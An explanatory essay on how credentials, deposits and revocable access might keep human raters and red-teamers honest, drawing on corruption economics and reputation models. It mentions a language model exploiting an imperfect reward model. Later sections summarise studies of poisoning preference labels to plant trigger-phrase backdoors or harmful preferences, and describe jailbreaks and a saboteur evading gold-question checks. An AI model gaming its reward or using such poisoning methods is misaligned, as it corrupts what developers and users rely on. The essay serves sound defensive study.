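# Credentials, Deposits and Revocable Access as Safeguards for Human Feedback and Red-Teaming

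## Who supplies human feedback, and three ways to keep them honest

In artificial intelligence, human feedback consists of the ratings, example answers and fault reports that people supply to help developers train and test a model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on it. Many of the people who supply it are not the developer's employees but contractors, gig workers, outside specialists, volunteers and ordinary users, and some are careless, dishonest or open to bribes. Developers, and the companies that recruit for them, can check credentials before anyone starts, hold something of value that a cheat would lose, or grant access that they can later withdraw. Landlords, licensing offices and online marketplaces use the same safeguards. It is less clear whether these safeguards make anyone more trustworthy or only change how much it takes to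 corrupt them.

Supplying human feedback is now an industry. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Applicants submit a form and do an interview with an AI system, which Mercor's staff then review (Fortune, 2026). Contractors set their own hours, with some working ten a week and others forty or more. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document obtained by Cox (*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 2026). A feedback pipeline is the process by which developers collect, check and use human feedback, and a contributor is anyone who adds to it.

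### From a comparison to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. At this stage it tends to reproduce the patterns in that text, including harmful and biased speech, as Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. The main remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) date the method's present form to 2017.

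Human feedback starts with a contributor reading a prompt, such as a request for help with a leaking tap, and two answers from the model, then marking the better one. Some interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers often reduce the rating to a choice between A and B before they train on it. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers ask for comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The preferred answer may still be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the other. When several people judge the same pair, the developer may take a majority vote.

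Nobody could pay people to judge every answer a model will ever give. Developers therefore use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives a numerical score to any answer. In the usual form, the gap between two scores stands for a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that the contributor chooses either one is 50 percent. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 73 percent. Training raises the score of the answer the contributor chose and lowers the other, with larger changes when the prediction was further off. The formula does not account for whether the contributor's choice was sincere.

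In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes in its definition of RLHF a constraint that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. The constraint matters because the reward model only approximates human opinion, and the language model can find answers that score well but that a person would not like. After this training, a contributor's choices on a few hundred prompts have some influence on how the model answers prompts that no human has judged.

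One newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Another, constitutional AI, reduces human labelling by having a model criticise and revise its own answers against written principles. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes both. Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown.

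People also contribute to training in other ways. Some write example answers from scratch or set tasks hard enough to challenge a strong model. Mercor's contractors grade work such as a financial memo or a legal brief against a detailed scoring guide. Users rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI lists users, human trainers and researchers among the sources of training data for its model GPT-5.6.

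Some contributors check other contributors. The instructions that Cox obtained tell these reviewers to look for signs that a colleague has secretly used AI, judge the overall pattern, and keep their reasons to themselves, since a cheat who knows the signs can hide them. They also forbid reviewers to use AI or AI-detection software, which the document calls unreliable. But the reviewers are contractors too, and may face the same temptations as the raters.

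Developers often don't work directly with any of these people. Lambert describes the common arrangement, in which a data vendor recruits the workforce, agrees on the instructions with the developer and delivers the results in weekly batches. The vendor, rather than the developer, may then decide whom to admit and whom to drop.

### Red-teaming

Red-teamers look for a model's faults by trying to make it produce harmful, false or dangerous output, and they write up what worked. The practice began in national security and spread to computer security, then to AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of red-teaming as structured testing to identify flaws and vulnerabilities, but notes that the field has not agreed on the scope of such tests or how to assess them.

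*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of problems found by outside testers. GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes imitated the user's own voice, and "visual synonyms" got past the image generator DALL-E's defences against sexual images. A typical report contains the prompt, the model's response, a category and a rating of the risk, and the developer can turn it into a regular test for later models.

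*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of red-teamers: specialists on staff, contractors from outsourcing firms, gig workers paid by the task, and unpaid volunteers, such as those who took part in a public challenge at the DEF CON security conference in 2023. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) classifies some exercises as involving fewer than a hundred people and others as involving a thousand or more. The same workforce may do both feedback and red-teaming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing together as work done by people on data platforms. Software now does much of the searching for weaknesses. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor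 time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards across the board. It also used human experts and external testers.

A dishonest red-teamer can hide a fault, sell it, or misuse the model, whereas a dishonest rater mostly just produces bad labels. The model may also be unprotected, since Ahmad and colleagues describe campaigns in which testers work on an early version before the developer has added any safety measures.

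### Shirkers, fraudsters and saboteurs

A shirker saves effort, for instance by choosing between two long answers without reading them. Evaluators are often paid per example, which, as Casper and colleagues note, gives them a reason to cut corners. A fraudster lies about identity or method to get paid, for instance by claiming a medical degree they lack, working through another person's account, or submitting a chatbot's text as their own. A saboteur wants the output to be wrong, and may be motivated by a grievance, a cause, or a payment from someone else.

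The three names describe breaches better than they describe people, because one person can fit more than one. One contractor told Cox about losing a job for secretly using AI after needing "a little boost", which combines a shirker's motive with a fraudster's method. Another, who had worked on models for several companies, admitted to sometimes choosing at random and sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose.

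The distinction matters because each kind of breach leaves different traces. Reviewers in Cox's account look for repeated words, too many dashes and suspiciously quick work, which are signs of pasted chatbot text. A saboteur who reads both answers carefully and then picks the worse one shows none of these signs. An identity check may stop someone who applies under a false name, but it doesn't detect a bored rater who used their real name. A genuine doctorate doesn't show whether its holder would accept a bribe.

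Gold questions, which are tasks with known answers that a platform mixes in with ordinary ones, have a similar weakness. Someone clicking at random will fail some of them, but a patient saboteur can answer every one correctly and misbehave only on the tasks they want to corrupt. Casper and colleagues describe a contributor who prefers harmful answers whenever a trigger phrase appears in the conversation and judges honestly the rest of the time, hoping to plant a hidden fault that the phrase will later set off. When they wrote, they thought it unclear how feasible such an attack would be. In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) had already distinguished untrustworthy workers, who get a simple test question wrong, from malicious ones, who pursue motives at odds with the task. They warn that a worker who is one is not necessarily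 the other.

Comparing contributors' answers helps keep them honest, but it can fail when accounts coordinate. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a person who runs several accounts, known as Sybil identities, and gives the same random answers from each, so that an honest worker on the same task looks like the outlier. Separate people can agree to do the same. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) singles out such collusion as a particular danger to statistical methods that assume annotators make errors independently.

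### Credentials, bonds and revocable privileges

A credential is evidence that someone checks before letting a person in, such as the degree certificate a school asks a new teacher for. In a feedback pipeline, it might be an identity document, a publication record or an interview like Mercor's. Anthropic vets individuals and organisations before giving them direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of its model with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

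A bond is something of value that a contributor forfeits if found to have broken the rules, like a tenant's deposit. It can be cash, blockchain tokens, or a scientific paper awaiting a decision. A contributor's good name can also serve as a bond, called a reputational bond, because it brings future work.

A revocable privilege is access or authority that a person keeps only while they behave well. For example, a library can cancel the card of a reader who doesn't return books. Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes an expert from a project once it confirms that they used AI.

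In practice the categories overlap. Someone with a well-paid place on a project stands to lose it, so the place itself acts as a kind of deposit. But revoking access also takes the offender off the work, whereas someone who has only forfeited a deposit may still be on the project.

### Selection and incentive

Suppose a platform starts requiring a $50 deposit from its raters, and false ratings fall by half. This could be a selection effect, where people who meant to cheat expected to lose the money and never signed up. It could also be an incentive effect, where the same people signed up as before but took more care because they had $50 at stake.

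A penalty can reduce dishonest feedback by giving contributors an incentive to behave or by selecting more honest contributors, and the platform sees the same fall either way. The incentive works only while the penalty stands and the contributor believes in it. Selection can outlast the penalty if it brought in people with scruples, but it offers little protection if someone tries to corrupt one of them a year later. A measure can also have one effect without the other. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* says that late payment, in effect a small bond made of the worker's own wages, can discourage fraudulent workers but doesn't prevent them from appearing, so platforms must still detect them.

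Selection can also turn away the wrong people, such as an honest rater without $50 to spare. Coyne shows that who counts as "qualified" depends on what the ratings are for. A developer who wants evidence about medicine should look for raters with medical knowledge, but one who wants raters to speak for the public needs a representative sample, which a demanding entry check would skew.

### What a safeguard might be doing

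The central question is whether fewer corrupted contributions reach the model when a developer or platform adds a credential, a bond or a revocable privilege, or whether they still arrive through other people, by another route, or at a higher price. The price of corruption is the smallest payment, or other gain, that makes breaking the rules worthwhile to a given contributor. A rater with a $50 deposit at stake may want more than $50 to cheat if they are certain to be caught, but much less if they are unlikely to be.

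A fall in the number of people caught cheating is weak evidence that cheating has fallen, because the number also falls when cheats learn to hide. A serious test needs a measure of quality that contributors cannot anticipate, such as having a trusted team re-judge a random sample of the work. Researchers could then tell different effects apart, because they would show up in different measurements.

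If a safeguard works by keeping bad contributors out, the group's membership changes, and those admitted do honest work even on tasks they believe nobody will check. If it works by deterrence, the same people would behave better once the penalty is introduced and slip back if the platform removes it. A safeguard could also move breaches elsewhere. Detecting this requires counting breaches across the whole pipeline, including rival platforms, new accounts and tasks the safeguard does not cover, because a single platform's figures could improve while the total stayed the same.

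The effect of a safeguard is hardest to detect when it only makes cheating more expensive. Evidence might come from black-market prices for verified accounts or the size of discovered bribes. Small-time cheating would stop while well-funded attempts continued. That would still help a developer whose only adversaries want quick money, but it would help much less against a government or competitor for whom a few thousand dollars is no obstacle.

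### Four questions for every case

These kinds of safeguards are used in settings that otherwise have little in common, including rating sites for AI training, online shops, scientific conferences and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. We can compare them by asking the same four questions about each.

A contributor's potential loss has to be measured by how much it matters to that person. A ban from a platform is serious for someone who lives on the income from it, but it hardly affects someone who logs in twice a year.

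The detection probability is the chance that somebody discovers a breach and traces it to the person responsible. A heavy penalty that is almost never imposed may deter less than a light one that nearly always is. Detection is difficult with preference ratings, because a rater who picks the worse of two answers can usually say that it was a matter of taste.

The severity of expulsion depends on how much money and time a contributor needs to come back under another name. If all they need is a new email address, expulsion is a small penalty.

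The developer, a vendor, a fellow contributor, a vote or an algorithm may determine whether a breach has happened and what follows. Any of these can produce a decision that is mistaken or that serves the decider's own interests. One of the pipeline design choices Coyne lists is whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected responses. An unexpected response may come from a cheat or from the one person in the pool who read the answers properly. If the judge cannot tell the two apart, a careful rater who wants to keep the job has a reason to start guessing what everyone else will say.

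## The economics of deposits, good names and cheap identities

Economists who study corruption usually start by assuming a person with no scruples and ask when that person would gain from cheating. Few contributors are like that, but the assumption is useful because it shows how much a deposit or the threat of dismissal can deter cheating on its own.

### The price of corruption

Suppose an outsider offers a rater a sum g to mark the worse of two answers as the better one. The platform has a probability p of discovering this and tracing it to the rater, who then forfeits a deposit B and loses the job. The job is worth V, meaning everything the rater would still have earned from it above what the next-best job pays. The rater gains g for certain and loses B + V with probability p. Someone who cares only about money therefore stays honest if

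g ≤ p(B + V),

which makes p(B + V) the price of corruption.

A rater who earns $400 a week more on a project than elsewhere, with ten weeks left, would lose $4,000 (V) if removed. If the platform detects one breach in twenty and holds no deposit, the rater's expected loss from a breach is $200. A $1,000 deposit raises it only to $250, since a cheating rater will probably get the deposit back. Detecting half of breaches, with no deposit, would raise it to $2,000.

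These figures assume that the rater keeps the bribe even if caught. In *Corruption Lecture*, the economist Olken teaches a version in which an official who is caught loses the bribe too. Only undetected cheats then profit, and the price becomes p(B + V)/(1 − p). For the same job without a deposit, that is about $211 at 5 percent detection and the full $4,000 at 50 percent. This version fits a shirker who clicks at random, because the platform can withhold the wages, but not a saboteur who was paid by someone else.

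Raising p takes more than frequent checks. In Olken's field experiment in Indonesia, randomly chosen villages were told that government auditors would definitely inspect their road projects, instead of the usual 4 percent chance. Engineers later took core samples of the finished roads, and the researchers compared their estimate of the real cost with the villages' accounts. About 28 percent of the reported spending on major items was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, and about 19 percent in the audited ones. The auditors found fault with 90 percent of the villages they visited, but mostly for problems such as missing receipts and skipped tendering rules, which prove little. Relatives of project heads and village officials also became more likely to get paid work on the audited projects, and the auditors did not look into this hiring. A platform that re-judged every label might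 similarly find many odd ratings but no proof of bad faith.

The chance of detection can also depend on how many other people are cheating. Olken illustrates this by setting p equal to the honest share of the group. On that assumption, the $4,000 job gives a price of $3,600 when one person in ten cheats and $800 when eight in ten do. Platforms that compare raters with one another face this problem directly, because a cheat stands out only among honest raters. A brief crackdown can therefore have lasting effects if it leaves a pool where cheats are easy to spot.

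### Who puts up the money

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered police officers and inspectors, whom a criminal may offer far more than their salary. They proposed that each recruit pay an entrance fee roughly equal to the temptation. The state would pay interest on the fee every year as part of the salary and return the fee as a pension, which an officer dismissed for corruption would lose. Honest officers would always have something to forfeit, but would earn no more than the market wage over a whole career.

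The timing of the pension matters because a rater has less to lose as the job nears its end. Our rater has $4,000 to lose with ten weeks left but only $400 in the final week, when a 5 percent chance of detection makes the price of corruption $20. If the platform returns a deposit only after checking the last batch of work, the rater still has that deposit to lose in the final week.

A big enough deposit could in theory replace inspection almost entirely. If a platform detected one breach in a hundred and wanted each breach to cost the rater $2,000 on average, the rater would need $200,000 at stake. The job accounts for $4,000 of that, so the deposit would have to be $196,000. Few raters have that much, and many don't have $1,000. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, point out that this obstacle is worst where breaches are hard to detect,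 because the deposit has to be largest there. Borrowing the money doesn't help much if the worker can go bankrupt. A high deposit therefore selects for wealthier raters, and there is no reason to think they read the answers more carefully.

Shapiro and Stiglitz think the more fundamental objection is that a firm holding a worker's deposit gains by accusing the worker of shirking and keeping the money. Outsiders usually can't see how hard someone worked, so they can't easily tell a false charge from a true one. Deferred pay creates the same temptation, since the firm can dismiss people shortly before the payout. A firm that cares about its reputation as an employer has some reason not to do this, but applicants often don't know whom it dismissed or why.

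Even if forfeited deposits go to charity, an employer can still profit from the power to forfeit them. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) explain in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* that an employer who can give a worker's bond to the Red Cross can threaten to do so unless the worker accepts lower pay.

False convictions lower the price of corruption. If the platform wrongly convicts honest raters with probability f, staying honest no longer guarantees keeping the job and the deposit, and the price becomes (p − f)(B + V). With 5 percent detection, 2 percent false convictions and no deposit, our rater's price drops from $200 to $120. A $1,000 deposit would also cost an honest rater $20 on average, which is a reason not to sign up. In preference rating, where an unusual opinion can look like sabotage, f may be close to p, and then a larger deposit hardly raises the price of corruption.

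Employers rarely behave as the simple theory recommends. If deposits worked freely, a firm would spend nothing on monitoring its staff and demand an enormous bond from each of them. In practice firms do monitor their staff. Dickens and colleagues report that in the 1980s Bank of America used 20 people and about $1 million a year to monitor the 3,500 employees of its credit card division. Dickens and colleagues doubt that poverty explains the lack of bonds, because most workers have some savings and firms don't ask even for those. They also doubt that the main reason is workers' fear that firms would seize their bonds unfairly. Large, well-known firms have the most to lose from cheating their staff, so they should find it easiest to collect bonds and pay lower wages, but they pay higher wages.

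They find law and fairness the most convincing explanations. At 5 percent detection, deterring a $200 fraud requires putting $4,000 at stake, twenty times the harm. English and American courts have long refused to enforce contract terms that they regard as penalties rather than estimates of damage, and managers may balk at imposing them. However, American courts have usually let a firm dismiss a shirker, even when the dismissal costs the worker far more than the shirking cost the firm.

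### Paying people enough to lose

If contributors can't put up a bond, the employer can create one by paying them more than they would get elsewhere, which raises V in the formula. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, modeled the same incentive for sellers who depend on repeat customers. A restaurant has something to lose by serving bad fish only if it makes a good profit on its regulars. In the model, a seller keeps its promises only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the gains from cheating. The price therefore generally has to stay above the competitive level, and buyers in effect pay for honesty. A good rating on an online marketplace can also serve as a bond if buyers pay extra for it.

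Shapiro and Stiglitz applied similar reasoning to wages. Let e be what a week's effort costs the worker, q the weekly chance of catching a shirker, b the weekly chance that the job ends anyway, and a the weekly chance that an unemployed worker finds another. Leaving out interest and unemployment benefit, the lowest weekly wage that prevents shirking is

e + e(a + b)/q.

In one example, effort costs a worker $100, shirking has a 5 percent chance of being detected, and the job has a 10 percent chance of ending for other reasons. The wage needed to keep the worker honest is $400 if a dismissed worker has a 5 percent chance each week of finding new work, and $1,300 if that chance is 50 percent. No wage is high enough if workers can start an equally good job as soon as they lose the old one. In the model, every firm pays more to keep its workers honest, so firms hire fewer people. The resulting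 unemployment deters shirking because dismissed workers have to wait for a new job.

A rater who can move straight to a rival platform is close to the case where no wage deters shirking. Shapiro and Stiglitz assumed, for simplicity, that all workers are alike, so an employer learns nothing about a worker from a past dismissal. If platforms shared reliable records of dismissals, every ban would be more damaging to the rater, including bans made by mistake.

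High pay has one advantage over a deposit because the employer holds no money it could confiscate. A firm that dismisses a well-paid worker on a false charge has to pay the replacement just as much. But higher pay also lets a fraudster gain more from a false degree, so an employer who relies on pay has more reason to check credentials.

Pay and detection are multiplied in the formula, so generous pay should do nothing if nobody ever checks. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, tracked what public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for basic supplies during a crackdown in 1996–97. An inflated price suggests a kickback. Prices fell by 15 percent in the first nine months, then rose again but stayed 10 percent below the old level. When auditing was most intense, purchasing officers' wages made no difference. When it eased to a moderate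 level, hospitals that paid their officers more kept more of the savings. *Pay for honesty*, a brief from the anti-corruption research centre U4, concludes that raising wages is unlikely to work where officials go unpunished. The hospital evidence comes from one city over a short period in which wages did not change, so better-paid officers may have differed in other ways.

### When a new name costs little

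The analysis so far assumes that dismissal is permanent. If an expelled contributor can return under another name at a cost of R, losing the old account costs only the smaller of V and R. People offer rater accounts for sale, so suppose one costs $70. With a 5 percent chance of detection and no deposit, the price of corruption then falls from $200 to $3.50, and raising the job's pay does not increase it.

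A $1,000 deposit added only a quarter to the price when dismissal was final. When an account can be replaced for $70, the same deposit raises the price about fifteenfold, from $3.50 to $53.50, because a new account doesn't bring back the forfeited money. The total is still small, and the platform would do better to make accounts harder to replace.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a community whose members can take new names for free. Players meet in random pairs each round, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see each name's past actions. After every round, a fixed share of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

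When people can't change their names, a simple rule keeps everyone honest: players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last round, and cheat anyone who broke it. Cheating a cooperator gains a player one extra point now. In the next round, the offender's partner cheats in return, so the offender gets −1 where an honest player would get 1. Only offenders who stay for that round lose those two points, so the rule works as long as no more than half the players leave each round.

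The rule fails when names are free, because a player can cheat, collect the extra point, and come back as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. The community could threaten to stop cooperating after a single offence, which would deter any player who thinks ahead. But people press the wrong key or lose their connection, and some enjoy causing trouble, so in a large group an offence would soon occur and end cooperation for everyone.

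A custom of making newcomers "pay their dues" can survive even when players can easily change names. Veterans cooperate with each other but sometimes cheat newcomers, who must cooperate anyway. Players who return under a new name have to go through this again. Genuine newcomers go through it too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. If a tenth of the players leave each round and errors are rare, veterans need to cheat newcomers in about 58 percent of their meetings to make starting over unattractive. The group then loses about 5 percent of what full cooperation would bring. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes.

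Rating platforms can impose dues more gently, for example by giving new accounts only badly paid or low-stakes tasks. Both raise R, because anyone who starts a new identity has to spend time working back up. In the model, dues waste the least when veterans receive what newcomers give up, so a probation that benefits nobody is less efficient.

An entry fee makes the dues explicit. Unlike a deposit, the fee is not refundable, so nobody has to decide whether a player has broken a rule. Friedman and Resnick count this as an advantage online, where people often distrust central authorities. But the same fee burdens some people more than others. In one of their examples, a fee reduces a poor player's payoff by its full amount and a wealthy player's by only a hundredth of it. If a tenth of players leave each round, the fee has to exceed about 111 points to deter a wealthy player from cheating for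 a one-point gain. A poor player, who can expect to earn only about 10 points in a lifetime of cooperation, will stay away.

Their other proposal is the once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A trusted intermediary certifies one name per person in each community, without learning which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography with envelopes. An applicant puts a letter stating the chosen name in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The applicant can then show that the name is certified. People may still join under ordinary names, but everybody treats those with suspicion, so honest players have a reason to use certified ones.

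This restores nearly full cooperation in the model without excluding the poor or exposing anybody's identity. It depends on reliably checking who is applying, and on people not letting others use their certificates. Someone who rents a neighbour's certificate gets a fresh start, and a neighbour who never intended to join the community may not mind.

Lending to strangers raises the same problem. Schneider and Taudien (2024), in *Credit and Anonymity*, study borrowers whose account histories are public but whose identities are secret. A new account can borrow very little, and its limit rises as it repays. Borrowers stick to one account because using a second takes time away from building up the first. Lenders must lend each account less than its owner would be willing to repay, because otherwise an established account would be worth no more than a new one and borrowing would collapse. The paper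 finds that a well-chosen account fee, which the operator shares out among users, supports more trade at every stage than reputation alone. The model assumes all borrowers have the same means, so it leaves out the people whom a fee would exclude.

### Names that change hands, wear off or buy access

A good record is evidence about the person who earned it, but that person may have sold it. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name and whose customers can't see when ownership changes. In this model, a market in names always develops, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy the good names, so a customer can't take a good name as proof of a good owner.

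A market in accounts has two opposite effects on contributors. Someone about to leave can sell a clean account, which gives them a reason to keep it clean until the last day, when future wages no longer do. Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, examines this possibility, starting from the familiar problem that people care less about their reputation as retirement approaches. Filipovich (2000), by contrast, finds in several model economies that trade in names doesn't improve what people sell and can make it worse. The market also lets an expelled cheat buy a replacement account. Where accounts are cheap, a clean one is hardly worth protecting and easy to replace, so the harm probably outweighs the benefit.

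Reputations can also wear off. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) models a long-lived player, such as a seller, whose customers don't know whether it always does good work or only when that is profitable. Customers see results that depend partly on luck. An opportunistic seller can profit for a long time by imitating a principled one, but once customers are nearly convinced, they put a bad result down to luck, so the seller can cut corners. The lapses accumulate in the record until customers work out what kind of seller they have. This result concerns the very long run, which may be longer than most careers on a rating platform. It is still a reason not to exempt long-serving contributors from checks, since a strong record lets them lapse occasionally with little damage to their reputation.

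Someone may also build a good name in order to exploit it. xz Utils is a free file-compression tool that a volunteer maintained largely alone, and many computers on the internet depend on it. In 2021 an account under the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. Other accounts, which many observers suspect belonged to the same operation, complained that the maintainer was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan gradually gained the authority to approve changes and publish new versions, and in early 2024 used it to add a hidden way to break into machines that ran the software. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it that March after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long, before the altered versions had reached most computers.

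In the formula, V is future income that a contributor wants to keep. Jia Tan's good name had little value of that kind because it was earned to carry out the attack. The years of useful work served as an entry requirement, much like a newcomer's dues, and led to control over a far more valuable target. That requirement would deter a petty fraudster but not a government. A project can still give long-serving contributors more authority, as long as someone else keeps checking how they use it.

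### Penalties and conscience

Most people don't take every bribe that would pay. Let k be the extra money it takes to overcome a contributor's reluctance to cheat, so that the price of corruption becomes p(B + V) + k. A deposit may weaken that reluctance and so reduce k. At 5 percent detection, a $1,000 deposit adds $50 to the price, so it does harm if it reduces k by more than $50.

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found that a fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. The study followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those six centres rose and eventually about doubled, while the four centres without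 a fine saw no such rise. When the six centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, lateness stayed high until the end of the study.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teachers until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents may have worried the centre would do something drastic about repeated lateness, and learned from the small fine that it wouldn't. Under either explanation, a much larger fine might well have got them to arrive on time.

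Later experiments have had mixed results. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed fifty of them and found that incentives often weaken people's willingness to do the right thing, but sometimes strengthen it. Much depends on how people interpret the penalty. They may conclude that the person imposing it distrusts them or is out for gain, or that the matter calls for calculation rather than conscience. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let members of a group pay to punish those who contributed too little to a common fund, and contributions rose sharply. In that case, the people imposing the penalty were contributing to the fund themselves.

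Employers seem to have reached a similar view from experience. Dickens and colleagues suspect that firms avoid bonds largely because asking for one signals distrust, and a measure aimed at a few shirkers can antagonise everyone else. Quietly dismissing those few causes less offence. The effect on a feedback pipeline depends on who contributes to it. Gig workers who already expect to be treated as suspects may have little goodwill to lose, but volunteers who write corrections or report faults for free may stop contributing if asked for a deposit.

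## Preference labels: what false ones do to a model, and how raters are tested

Someone who bribes a rater wants to change the model, so how much they will offer depends on how much a few false labels can change it. Whether the rater accepts depends partly on how likely the platform is to notice.

Most sets of preference labels contain many mistakes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites several in which more than 20 percent of the labels are noise. Developers train on them anyway because random mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a saboteur's false labels all push the model in the same direction.

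### How few false labels it takes

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) made one of the early measurements of the effect of false labels in *RLHFPoison*. They reversed 5 percent of the labels in a set of safety comparisons and trained a language model on the altered set. They wanted the model to give longer answers, since AI companies often charge by length. It gave longer answers than an untampered model to 73 percent of test prompts, or 57 percent when they chose the labels less carefully. With the carefully chosen labels, the average answer grew from 63 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 86. Safety tests showed only slight damage. The reward model became one percentage point worse at telling safe answers from harmful ones, and the share of harmful answers rose from about 7 to 10 percent.

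The choice of labels matters even more in *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025). *SAFER* trained small reward models on about 102,000 comparisons and tested how well they recognised safe answers. One model scored 92 out of 100 with the original labels. Reversing a random 0.5 percent of the labels left it at 93, but reversing the 0.5 percent most informative about safety lowered it to 83. Reversing the most informative 5 percent lowered the safety score to 72, while the score for ordinary chat stayed at about 90. Reversing a random 5 percent left the safety score unchanged but lowered the chat score to 84.

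Half a percent of that dataset is about 510 labels, which one rater could produce in a few days. But Shi and colleagues picked those labels from the whole dataset by examining the reward model's internals. A rater who receives a random 1% of the tasks would see about five of the 510. The result therefore applies more directly to someone with access to all the data, such as an employee of the data vendor.

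In 2023, Casper and colleagues thought it unclear whether a rater could plant a hidden fault that a particular phrase would trigger. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that it depends on the training method. With direct preference optimisation, which uses no reward model, corrupting 2 percent of the comparisons made a small model comply with harmful requests whenever the phrase appeared. With a separate reward model, corrupting even 5 percent had no meaningful effect, but the attack worked when the researchers also corrupted some of the example answers from an earlier training stage. Neither set of false data worked alone, so a developer who tested each source separately could have found no problem with either. The attack involves adding the phrase to prompts. Raters who only choose between answers cannot do this, but some contributors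 also write prompts.

A small batch of false specialist labels can do damage well outside its own subject. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, gave two leading open reward models an extra round of training on 1,000 comparisons in which harmful medical or financial advice always won. One of the models had never preferred the harmful answer in their tests. Afterwards it did so in 86 to 97 percent of pairs from other fields, such as law and home repairs. Its score on a standard benchmark fell by only about five points, to 79, which was still higher than the other model's score before any tampering. When the extra round instead rewarded the politer of two sound medical answers, the model preferred harmful advice in fewer than 10 percent of pairs. Every label in the harmful round was false, so the experiment is closer to a developer buying a whole round of labels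 from one corrupt supplier. It doesn't measure what a few dishonest raters could do among many honest ones.

Ordinary users can corrupt a model too if the developer trains on their votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one user, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, could change a model for all its users, making it repeat invented facts, write less secure code or give false financial news. Such a user has no wages or job to lose, and may be able to open a new account with just an email address.

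### One rater among many

A rater can also distort a model without meaning any harm. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers raters who sincerely disagree about what makes a good answer and may exaggerate their preferences to get their way. In this setting, the developer wants the model that satisfies the raters most on average.

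Suppose ten raters compare a plain and an ornate style, and the developer adopts the one with the higher average value. Nine raters value plain at 1 and ornate at 0, and the tenth feels the opposite. If everyone is honest, plain wins by 0.9 to 0.1. If the tenth rater's labels imply a value of 10 for ornate, ornate's average rises to 1.0 and it wins, though the other nine get nothing from it. Raters who only compare answers can't state a value directly, but they can exaggerate by choosing the same style every time, because the developer infers how strongly they feel from how reliably they choose it.

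Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can cause arbitrarily large misalignment. In their example, a rater who disagrees with the others overstates a preference for a feature of the answers that no rater cares about. An existing training method designed for people with differing tastes then produces a model that barely satisfies the group, no matter how good the best available model is.

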